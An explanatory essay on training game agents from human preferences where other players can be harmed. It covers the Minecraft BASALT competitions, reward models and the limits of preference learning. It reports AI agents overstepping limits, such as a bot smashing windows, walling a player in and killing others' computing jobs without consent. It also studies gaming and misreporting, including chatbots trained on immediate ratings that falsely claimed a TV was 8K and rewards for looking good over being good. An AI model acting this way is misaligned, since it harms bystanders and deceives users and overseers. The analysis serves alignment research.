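# Training game agents from human preferences when other players can be harmed

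## The problem of a useful bot on a shared server

Training a game agent from human preferences means using people's judgments of its behaviour, instead of a score, to decide what it learns to do. The *agent* is the AI system that walks, digs, builds and perhaps chats inside the game. This training is simplest when the agent has a world to itself and the people it works for are the ones judging it. On a shared server, other players can lose something because of the agent's work, and nobody may have asked them about it.

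The difficulty is greatest in open-ended games, where players choose their own goals and nothing counts as winning. Minecraft is the standard example. Its world is made of cubic blocks, which players break to gather materials and stack to build things. Some players kill the game's dragon, but many never try. They build houses and sculptures, design automatic farms, make working computers out of the game's own parts, trade with one another, or invent smaller games such as obstacle races. Many play on a server, a shared copy of the world that persists between visits, so players can later admire or destroy what others have built.

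In chess, a stronger player is better at what everyone came to do, but being skilled at Minecraft doesn't make someone good to play with. A clumsy newcomer who asks before borrowing an axe gets invited back. Somebody who mines quickly and fights well can still make a server miserable, and players call it *griefing* when someone spoils others' game on purpose, for instance by destroying their buildings. A skilled bot could do the same damage without any ill intent, just by fetching what somebody asked for.

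### Where the problem comes from

The version of the problem that involves a ban began as a reader's comment on a published chat between the blogger Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. The chat, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023), discusses how hard it is to get the right goals into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas. Alexander asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI trained in Minecraft, with rewards for accomplishments such as getting diamonds or slaying dragons. He asked whether it would single-mindedly pursue the next item on the list or end up with a jumble of separate drives, for food, good tools and experience points, much as humans did through evolution.

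Yudkowsky said he had never played Minecraft. He guessed that DeepMind could build a strong player with the methods it had used on the strategy game StarCraft, and that choosing what to reward would be "a pretty nontrivial part of the operation", since the game might have no useful points system. He sketched two ways to choose the reward. Programmers could write code that detects the usual achievements and rewards each one only once, so that the system keeps trying new things. Or they could train a system to predict the Minecraft world, collect human feedback on accomplishments that look interesting, train the system further to predict that feedback, and use the prediction as the target.

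Alexander's question included multiplayer games with text chat between teammates. Yudkowsky thought this was by far the hardest part, because training data for it would be scarce, and asked to leave it out. Alexander agreed, and the rest of the exchange concerned one system and its achievements. Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about that case. If the training target specifies everything the designers want, and the system is later used in a world that matches the one it trained in, then mistakes show up during training and further training removes them. A shared server breaks both conditions, because a list of achievements leaves out the other players, and those players change from one server to the next.

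The commenter proposed bringing other players back into the challenge by asking for a bot that does useful things "without having the rest of the players vote to ban your bot". Solo Minecraft is a different experience, the commenter argued, and the game is interesting as a lower-resolution version of real life, which requires other people. Players pick up vague, unwritten norms as they go. It is typically fine to take some things from a neighbour's chest, the box where players store their goods, but not to take all of them. On some servers a player may occasionally ambush another and take their belongings, but not all the time. The commenter thought this challenge got at something relevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people actually want.

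The commenter expected most attempts to use something like reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a model to human judgments of behaviour and then trains the agent to score well on that model. The commenter did not expect such methods to scale to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or to be of much direct use in building a system powerful enough to end the danger from other AIs, but gave no argument for this. The commenter also conflated success in Minecraft with success at superintelligence. A method might produce a tolerable Minecraft neighbour and still fail for a system that can outwit everyone judging it.

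### Two earlier sketches of the same idea

The commenter vaguely remembered people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, working on a Minecraft AI that would help players. The commenter assumed that nothing very impressive had come of it. Rohin Shah replied that this was probably his work. He said the helpful bot was a long-term vision, out of reach at the time with the computing power that academics can afford.

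Shah was the lead organizer of BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, a competition that seven CHAI members helped to launch, according to CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021). In the competition's proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) hoped eventually to build agents that follow arbitrary plain-language instructions on public multiplayer servers. Such agents might also work out for themselves what large project the people there are working on, and help, "while adhering to the norms and customs followed on that server". The competition was a much smaller first step, with four tasks and each agent alone in its world. One task, building a house in a village, forbade any damage to the village, but no human players lived there.

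Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because an open-ended game is a good test of learning from people. In many Atari games, an agent that misses the winning moves gets stuck or dies, so an agent driven by curiosity alone tends to score well even without seeing the score. Shah and colleagues cite a similar result for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. A learning method that in effect gave the robot a constant reward at every step still brought it to about a third of expert performance, because surviving goes along with doing well. Success in games like these is weak evidence that an agent has learned what people wanted, since it would have learned much the same behavior from the game alone. Minecraft gives fewer such hints, because players are as free to flatten a village as to build one.

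Encultured AI wanted to build a business on testing AIs among human players. In its 2022 announcement, credited to Andrew Critch and Nick Hay in LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)*, the company said it would make a video game in which many people could have fun in many different ways, and then let experimental AIs in. It argued that if a new AI ruined the fun, that would be a good reason to keep it from acting on its own in the real world. The company hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI laboratories to have their systems play in a way that humans would end up endorsing. A game company loses customers when its game stops being fun, so it has a commercial reason to notice when an AI spoils the game.

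Critch and Hay considered that an AI might wreck things that players own in the game, or subtly change the game's culture in ways people dislike. Players would spot a broken wall at once, but a slow change in how they treat one another is much harder to attribute to anyone. A bot could cause such a change while pleasing every player it helped. The plan never got a proper trial. Readers of the announcement warned that making a successful game is very hard, and one estimated about an 80% chance that the company would give up within a year. The company later turned to healthcare; Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* offers patient advocacy and support for clinicians.

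### The tree house and the windows

Language models have since made part of Shah's vision easy to achieve. Anyone with an open-source program and access to a model can now put a bot on a server and give it orders in English. Getting the bot to follow the server's customs is harder. In a story that circulated among people interested in Minecraft as a test of alignment, a player asks a bot for wood, and the bot chops down the player's wooden tree house to get it. In a similar story, a player asks for help staying safe, and the bot walls the player in.

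A first-hand account supports the story about the walls. Micael, in *AI trying to play Minecraft*, reposted a report by an X user, repligate, who had helped put two of Anthropic's models on a server. Opus was harmless and often did nothing in the game because it was role-playing in the chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since superseded, pursued whatever goal the players gave it. When they wanted gold, it got gold but left holes in the landscape that repligate kept falling into. Whenever it brought goods back to a chest in the players' house, it smashed the windows to get in and out, though the house had a door. When told to protect the players, it teleported from one to the next every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby, which worked very well. When someone then told it to protect repligate in particular, it wrote a routine that stacked blocks around repligate. Repligate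 took this for an attack and tried to run, but the barrier adapted to each new position.

This is one player's anecdote, and the software may also be partly at fault, because bots of this type can act on blocks they have not looked at. For example, a single command fetches wood without showing the model where it comes from. People also disagree about what Minecraft tests can show about more capable systems. The tree house story is best taken as an illustration, since repligate's account doesn't include a felled tree house. But the problem is still clear from what happened to the windows. Sonnet did its jobs effectively, and nobody had told it to spare the windows because nobody would think of saying so to a person.

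The people harmed here were also the ones giving the orders. Someone whose own tree house is torn down can complain to the bot, and a bot that learns from complaints can learn from that. But if the tree house belongs to another player, the person who asked for wood gets it and may be too pleased to complain.

### Sixty-four logs

Suppose a bot joins a Minecraft server with ten players, and one of them asks it for 64 logs, a full stack. The nearest forest is 1,200 blocks off, nearly five minutes' walk each way. A tree house that another player built is close by and has more than enough logs in it. A neighbour keeps 128 logs in an unlocked chest next door.

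The *user* is the player who made the request. A *bystander* is any other player the bot's actions affect, such as the owner of the tree house if the bot damages it with an axe. Training adjusts the bot's *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The *reward* is the number that scores the bot's behaviour during training.

Suppose the designers give the bot one point for each log delivered and subtract one point for each minute spent. Raiding the chest takes one minute and earns 63 points. Dismantling the tree house takes three minutes and earns 61. Walking to the forest and chopping the wood takes thirteen minutes and earns 51. The reward ranks the options in roughly the reverse of the order most players would choose, even though it accurately describes what the user asked for.

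A penalty of more than 12 points for robbing the chest, and more than 10 for tearing down the house, would make the bot gather logs in the forest instead. But the program has to detect when the penalty applies. In the game's data, a log in somebody's wall is the same block as a log in a wild tree, and the chest opens for anyone. If this server has the custom from the comment, taking five logs from the chest is acceptable and taking all 128 is not. It is unclear whether the custom allows taking 64, which is exactly half.

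A *side effect* is a change to the world that the task did not require and that someone would object to. Felling the tree house would be a side effect, but leaving stumps in the distant forest usually is not, because the logs must come from somewhere and nobody minds. A *norm* is a community's shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which its members uphold by how they react. Some actions both break a norm and cause a side effect, but a bot that wanders through a neighbour's house without touching anything may break a norm without causing a side effect.

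*Sanctions* are reactions that show a behaviour is not permitted, from a rebuke in the chat to a ban. The most severe is *removal*, which excludes a player from the game by vote, report or moderator's decision.

### Several players, several rewards

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has $N$ players, eleven here with the bot. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which covers every block, chest and player position. Each player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and the choices together form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and each player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s, a)$. If every player follows a policy $\pi_i$, the long-run value of the game to player $i$ is

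$$V_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the difficulty is in $r_i$. Nobody has written down the ten people's reward functions, and the people themselves could not do so if asked. The designers choose the bot's reward. If they copy the user's, the bot will cut down the tree house whenever the user cares enough about the logs and too little about the neighbour. If they add up everyone's, they must estimate how much the tree house matters to its owner and weigh that against ten minutes of the user's time. The transition rule $P$ adds another difficulty, because the next state depends on what all eleven players do, so the bot may not have caused a change that follows its action.

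In this scheme, removal is a state in which the bot can no longer act or earn reward, so a bot trained for long-run reward has something to lose from a ban. It can avoid one by leaving the chest alone, or by emptying it while the owner is offline. Alexander and Yudkowsky began their conversation with the same ambiguity in children, who may respond to punishment for stealing by learning not to steal or by learning not to get caught. Alexander wondered why an AI wouldn't learn not to steal, as most children do. Yudkowsky answered that children are born with machinery for turning such experiences into morals, and that training a neural network on a reward would not reproduce it.

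## Training an agent from human comparisons

Yudkowsky suggested training a system to predict human feedback and then using its predictions as the target. This had been a working method for about six years by the time of that chat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a score. Others had already learned rewards from human ratings, but on much simpler problems. Modern RLHF usually follows the 2017 method.

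### From two clips to a reward

The agent plays the game while software records what it sees and does. The software picks two short clips, one or two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the software leaves the pair out of the training data. A neural network called the *reward model* learns from these choices to assign each moment of play a predicted reward, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent's policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. People then compare clips of the improved policy's play too.

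Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier to give in some domains, and the reward model learned just as well from them. The judges also don't need to be able to do the task. For example, most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, even if they couldn't demonstrate one by controlling a simulated robot's joints.

The step from choices to numbers uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Write $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's number when the agent sees $o_t$ and does $a_t$, and $R(A)$ for the sum of these numbers over clip $A$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

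$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves it towards 0 or 1. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap in points to calculate each player's chance of winning.

Suppose the bot from the last section is learning to fetch logs, and its reward model has so far learned only to reward collecting them. In clip A, the bot pulls logs out of the wall of a tree house, and the model gives the clip a total reward of 2.0. In clip B, it gets logs more slowly by chopping a wild tree, for a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts a 0.82 probability that a person will prefer clip A, but the person picks clip B.

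Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its *loss*, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is $-\ln 0.18 \approx 1.70$. If the person had picked the tree house, as the model expected, it would have been 0.20, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals would have been about four and a half times smaller. After enough choices like this one, the wild tree scores higher, and the policy earns more reward by walking to the forest. This works only if the person notices that the logs in clip A were part of someone's house.

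The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 102 and 100.5 would also have given 0.82, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

The method also allows for careless judges by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin flip. This reduces the loss from a single misclick on a pair whose predicted reward totals differ by 10 from about 10 to about 3. Without it, fitting the misclick distorts the model.

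The method needs little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, so the 700 comparisons used for a simulated robot task come to less than an hour. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours each. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model supplied the rest. But people have to keep judging while the policy improves. If they stop early, the policy can drift into behaviour that nobody has compared and that the reward model scores too highly.

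Researchers have since changed parts of this method. *SP3O* (2026) uses no reward model and updates the policy from estimates of how much better one clip is than the other. *PAWS* (2026) updates the policy on whole segments instead of single steps, but still uses short, fixed-length segments because it is hard to collect reliable human preferences between long recordings.

### Why agents start by copying people

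A judge can only choose between things the agent has done. An untrained agent in a large 3D game mostly bumps into walls, and comparing two clips of that provides very little information for training the reward model. Developers therefore usually begin with *imitation learning*, which trains the policy to predict what a human player would do next.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tested the whole sequence on Bleeding Edge, a console game for two teams of four. Each player starts on a small island and has to cross it to reach one of three jumppads, which throw the player onto the main map. The crossing takes about ten seconds if done well, but an agent pressing buttons at random never reached a jumppad.

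Jelley and colleagues first trained a network on 9,875 hours of recorded human play from 8,788 matches. The agent saw only the screen and acted through a gamepad's buttons and sticks. It reached one of the three jumppads in 56% of its attempts and favoured the middle one, as the human players did. They then trained it further on 300 successful crossings, 100 for each jumppad, and its success rate rose to 89%. A network trained on those 300 crossings alone failed about twice as often. The agent with the broader training recovered better when it drifted somewhere the 300 examples didn't cover.

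Jelley and colleagues point out that imitation copies everything in the recordings, including what novices and malicious players do. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a considerate agent, because an agent trained on unfiltered recordings from a public Minecraft server would presumably learn some griefing along with the building.

Preference training can then select among the habits the agent has copied. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always took the left jumppad. They recorded the agent's attempts and ranked them, with the left jumppad above the others, any jumppad above none, and quicker attempts above slower ones. They built the reward model on top of the agent's own network, which already represented the game well. After about 100 comparisons, the reward model could predict more than 90% of the choices between attempts it hadn't seen. After another 9,600 attempts, roughly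 a day of play, the agent consistently took the left jumppad.

The right jumppad should have been just as easy, but after a day of the same training the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Jelley and colleagues traced the problem to the 300 crossings. After training on them, the agent almost never went right if it started on the right-hand side of the island, so in half of its attempts there was hardly any success to reinforce. They fixed this by having the agent imitate the 20% of its recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest before starting reinforcement learning. The agent then learned to go right within the same training budget.

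The same thing could easily happen with manners. If a bot never asks before opening a chest, the judges never see a clip of it asking, so they can't choose that behaviour even if they would like it.

A program made every choice in this experiment by the same rule. The result is good evidence that the training works when the preferences are clear. The experiment didn't test the method with people who disagree or lose concentration, and the ranking didn't depend on what happened to other players.

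Robotics researchers use the same order of training. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and has a person take over when the robot is about to make a mistake. The person's correction counts as the preferred behaviour and the robot's plan as the rejected one. During this stage, the robot also keeps training on the original demonstrations.

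### The BASALT competitions

Shah's BASALT competitions tested learning from people on four Minecraft tasks with no score:

- In FindCave, the agent has three minutes to find a natural cave, without digging down to one.
- In MakeWaterfall, it builds a beautiful waterfall in the mountains and takes a "photograph" of it from a good angle.
- In CreateVillageAnimalPen, it builds a pen beside a village house and gets two animals of the same kind into it.
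- In BuildVillageHouse, it has twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village and then show it off by looking around.

Teams could use almost any method. In 2021 they received 40 to 80 recordings of people doing each task, according to the competition's web page, AIcrowd's *Problem Statements*. The organisers retrained the leading entries, allowing up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

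People also judged the agents. A judge read the task, watched videos of two agents attempting it from the same starting point, and decided which had done better. The organisers turned thousands of these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They rescaled the ratings for each task so that no single task would dominate, then averaged them. The scores are relative to the other entries, so they can't be compared from one year to the next.

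The top three teams of 2021 had close scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while a simple imitation program that the organisers supplied scored −0.21. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, thought a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three. The winner, KAIROS, trained a classifier on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and animals, learned to navigate by imitation, and used hand-written rules for most of the rest. The runner-up, Obsidian, used imitation alone.

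Only the third-placed team, NotYourRL, tried the method of Christiano and colleagues, and it ran out of time to collect human choices. Instead, it labelled pairs of clips automatically, preferring human clips to the agent's, the agent's to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these labels correctly, but training the agent on it made no visible difference, so the team left it out of its entry. None of the top teams used live human feedback. The best agents succeeded far less often than people, even at finding a cave.

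For 2022 the organisers supplied a much better starting point, a network that OpenAI had trained by imitation on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. The entries could now all get around the world competently. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reported these average scores:

| Entry | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | Playing the game | 2.43 and 2.17 |
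| GoUp (1st) | Image recognition and scripts, with some imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Finding similar moments in human recordings and copying the actions | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Imitation with extra weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Plain imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus a reward model from comparisons | −0.38 |
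| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The two teams that worked hardest on learning from comparisons finished slightly below plain imitation. KAIROS had won the year before with its scripts. The gaps are tiny and the teams had little time and computing power, so the rankings don't settle whether comparisons help in Minecraft. KABasalt spent much of its effort on getting incompatible software to work together. The advisers gave both attempts research prizes. The evidence suggests that in 2022 nobody had yet gotten preference training to improve results on these tasks.

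The organisers then released the recordings and judgments as a dataset. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes 26 million pairs of images and actions from nearly 14,000 videos of human play, totalling 361 hours. The dataset also includes 3,049 comparisons by 65 paid judges, who gave reasons for their choices and answered more specific questions. Their answers show differences that a pass or fail would miss. For example, GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but put them in worse places and took worse pictures.

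### Was the village harmed?

The village tasks are the closest BASALT came to addressing side effects. The instructions on MineRL's task page for the animal pen include "Do not harm villagers or existing village structures", and the village house task has a similar rule. The organisers' 2022 examples of harm were taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. As exceptions, they allowed an agent to reshape the ground to make room for its pen or house, and to kill surplus animals that had wandered into its own pen. Without these exceptions, an agent that followed the rule literally might not have dug at all.

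For both tasks, the judges had to say whether each player had harmed the village. Milani and colleagues turned the answers in *BEDD* into a score for "least village harm", on which no learning algorithm did better than the human experts. They also warned that a random agent should do badly on everything except this. An agent that presses keys at random is unlikely to finish a pen or demolish a house, so a good harm score is impressive only if the agent also completes the task.

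The judges' answers about harm had no fixed weight in the ranking, which depended only on who was "better overall". Each judge decided how much a smashed farm should count against a finished pen. The teams couldn't train on the answers because the judging took place after they had submitted their agents. But they had demonstrations from people given the same instructions about harm, so an agent could learn some restraint by copying them.

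This was an easier version of the problem. The villagers are characters run by the game, and the judges enforced a rule written into the task. On the server with the tree house, the agent gets a request for 64 logs with no list of things to leave alone, and the person who would object may not be watching.

### Stronger agents, fewer human judges

BASALT's scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a team of agents running on a version of Google's Gemini 4 has since beaten the game. That usually means killing its dragon, which takes much longer than the BASALT tasks of finding a cave or building a pen.

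Agents are also becoming more flexible. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes an agent that learned from internet video and can pursue new goals without specific training on them. This brings agents much closer to Shah's helpful bot, at least in skill.

Agents still commonly start by learning from imitation, but the feedback in later training now often comes from something other than a person. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that learned from about 2,400 hours of recorded play and then from 1,000 hours of annotated play in the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. Its last stage of training rewarded results that the game could confirm. *Apprentice* (2026) uses expert programs to demonstrate good play and to judge each step the agent takes. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, has practised in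 AI-generated environments with rewards based on the company's Gemini model, according to *Player-1* (2026).

Some of this work still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but with an AI making the choices. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a model that can interpret video compares the racing agents in pairs, and Bradley-Terry turns its choices into a ranking. A person then comments on the best agent, and the comment goes into the instructions for designing the next round of rewards.

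Automatic judges are cheap and can run indefinitely, and they are adequate for a task like killing the dragon. A program that checks whether a neighbour minds losing a wall is much harder to write. Human preferences still influence some of these agents indirectly, because developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons of written answers. An agent may learn fairly well from this what people consider rude, but those people were judging text, not a bot's conduct on a server.

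Judging an agent one step at a time can be misleading, even on ordinary tasks. *GameWorld* (2026) includes a case from a Minecraft clone in which each action looks sensible and makes some progress, yet the agent misses its target. A judge who saw only short clips might have approved of every action.

The newest Minecraft benchmarks mostly test the agent's own abilities. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests exploration, *Mine Odyssey* (2026) spatial skill, *EviCraft* (2026) finding things out of sight, and *LiveCraft* (2026) long tasks in real time. AssistanceZero, a building assistant from 2025, works alongside a human player, but only one. No published work seems to measure how any of the strongest current agents affects other people's belongings or enjoyment on a shared server.

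## Why human comparisons may not scale to a shared world

Preference training works best when the judges know what they want, can see what the agent did, and mostly agree with one another. A server with ten players may meet none of these conditions. Training may fail there for several separate reasons, and fixing one problem often doesn't help with the others. Some are easy to fix, for example by asking different people, but others would remain even if every player on the server judged as many clips as needed.

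### The judge is the person who asked

Suppose the user who wanted 64 logs also compares the clips. If they don't care about the neighbour, they will prefer the quick raid on the chest to the long walk to the forest, and the reward model will correctly learn that they like fast deliveries. More comparisons from the same user would only reinforce this.

Harm to people outside the conversation is common. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people or organisations that weren't using the system. Public reports probably overstate this share, since a user who gets a bad answer rarely makes the news. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, includes a case in which an impostor got an assistant to broadcast false claims about someone else. The harm can also be ordinary. In an example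 from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, and the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to testing the problem. It gave 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent each and had the agents share an overnight computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. The comparison between companies calls for some caution because Sonnet 5 also judged what counted as consent. But the spread is wide enough to show that serving one user doesn't force an agent to interfere with other users' jobs.

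Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so rewarding the group's total output would have encouraged the interference.

Agents can also be too deferential. In a second experiment, urgent patients' agents had to find same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine patient to another appointment. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they usually booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving anyone. A short set of instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, raised the success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. A Minecraft bot that never touched anything near another player's land would be too deferential in a similar way.

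The judge doesn't have to be the user. The BASALT judges had no stake in the village, and the organisers asked them specifically whether the agent had harmed it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed how much the question matters. They trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on judgments of helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on judgments of harmlessness.

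However, the second model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful of two ordinary answers, choosing it 49.5% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of judgment preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Designers who want both helpfulness and harmlessness would do better to keep the two scores separate and decide openly how to trade them off.

Written guidance can also account for bystanders. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. So the objection is to a particular choice of judge. It still partly applies on a real server, where the bot's operator is likely to collect ratings from whoever gave the order, because that person is online and paying attention.

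### What a clip leaves out

A judge who cares about the neighbour still has to know what happened to them, and a clip of a second or two can't show the neighbour opening an empty chest the next day.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference training does when judges see only part of what happened. In their model, judges form beliefs about the unseen part and compare clips by how good they expect the whole course of events to be. If the training method assumes that the judges saw everything, the agent learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

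The log errand shows how this could happen. Let the user's 64 logs be worth 5 points to the judge, who also cares about the neighbour. A long walk to the forest costs 1 point, so that trip is worth 4. Emptying the neighbour's chest costs 12, so the raid is worth −7. The judge sees the bot disappear behind a house and return a minute later with the logs. They think there is a probability $p$ that it robbed a chest, and otherwise assume that it found spare logs nearby, which would be worth the full 5. Their estimate is

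$$5(1-p) + (-7)p = 5 - 12p.$$

This is higher than 4 whenever $p$ is below one in twelve. A judge who is 5% suspicious values the raid at 4.4, which is 11.4 points too high, and so prefers it to the honest trip. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent raises its apparent performance by making people overestimate it more. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever the judge liked.

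Excessive suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose there really are spare logs behind the house, free for anyone to take. A judge with $p = 0.5$ values the quick trip at −1, so the bot learns to walk to the forest, where everyone can see that it is behaving, and wastes a point. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it. They proved that, in their setting, if training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

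One remedy is to model what the judge can see and what they believe. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four small test cases about installing software. Ordinary training failed in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though the team attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices fitted several different sets of values, and no amount of data could have distinguished them. The method also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, which differ from person to person. For a game, it may be easier to show judges more of the world. A server can record who opened each chest and who broke each block, and the judge could see that list next to the clip.

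### Rewarding a good impression

Training also reinforces behaviour that exploits the judge's blind spots, so the gap between how good the behaviour looks and how good it is can widen as training continues. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see a table of three products' prices and features, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and judged the conversations. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell, eventually below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to tell customers who wanted an 8K television that a set was 8K when it wasn't.

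Liang and colleagues then delayed the judge's feedback. Another model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the judge sees the result before choosing between conversations. The chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, because what it tells the customer doesn't affect whether the simulated television is 8K.

Two hundred people tested the resulting chatbots and rated the service twice, right after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

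| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots would have seemed equally good to anyone who saw only the immediate ratings. The models were small and are long outdated, but the incentive doesn't depend on their size. Current models still make things up in shared settings. Paliskara and colleagues list fabricated claims among the behaviours that were associated with poor results for the group, though their experiments don't show that training for approval was the cause.

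Delayed feedback is the best answer to the problems of short clips and good impressions. A judge could see the server a day later, with the neighbour in front of an empty chest. But delayed feedback is harder to apply on a shared server than in a shop. The customer in the experiment bore the consequences and knew what they had wanted, whereas someone judging the bot has to know that the chest mattered to its owner. If the designers simulate the owner's reaction, the simulator already has to include the server's customs. Ten other players have also been acting in the meantime, so a judge shown only the later scene may blame the bot for someone else's theft or miss a theft by the bot.

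### Counting choices without weighing them

Now suppose all ten players judge the bot, they see everything, and they answer honestly. The question is whether it may borrow from unlocked chests. Six players mildly like the idea because it makes the bot faster, and borrowing is worth +1 to each of them. The other four own the well-stocked chests and strongly object, at −5 each. If everyone picks the option they prefer, borrowing wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model fits this best when its score for borrowing is higher than its score for leaving the chests alone by

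$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

An agent trained to maximise this reward will borrow every time. The total effect on the players is $6 \times 1 + 4 \times (-5) = -14$.

If the four owners had minded only slightly, at −0.1 each, the total would have been +5.6, but the comparisons would have been the same. No method that uses only these answers can tell the two servers apart, however many answers it gets. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*, and here it is the identity of the judge. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot stops mentioning them. This slightly improves the service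 for the majority and badly hurts the students who needed the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that, with more than two options, standard preference learning ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, so the ranking can depend on which options are in the pool. Suppose the alternative to borrowing is to ask the owner first, and borrowing wins 60% of those comparisons. Now add some clips in which the bot asks in a badly spelled message. Everyone prefers the well-spelled request to the misspelled one, but borrowing still wins 60% of comparisons against either, so it averages 60%. The well-spelled request wins 40% against borrowing and 100% against the misspelled one, for an average of 70%. Adding the misspelled request has therefore moved the well-spelled one ahead of borrowing. Conitzer, Freedman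 and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that near-copies like this are probably common among a chatbot's answers, and the same is presumably true of clips of a game agent.

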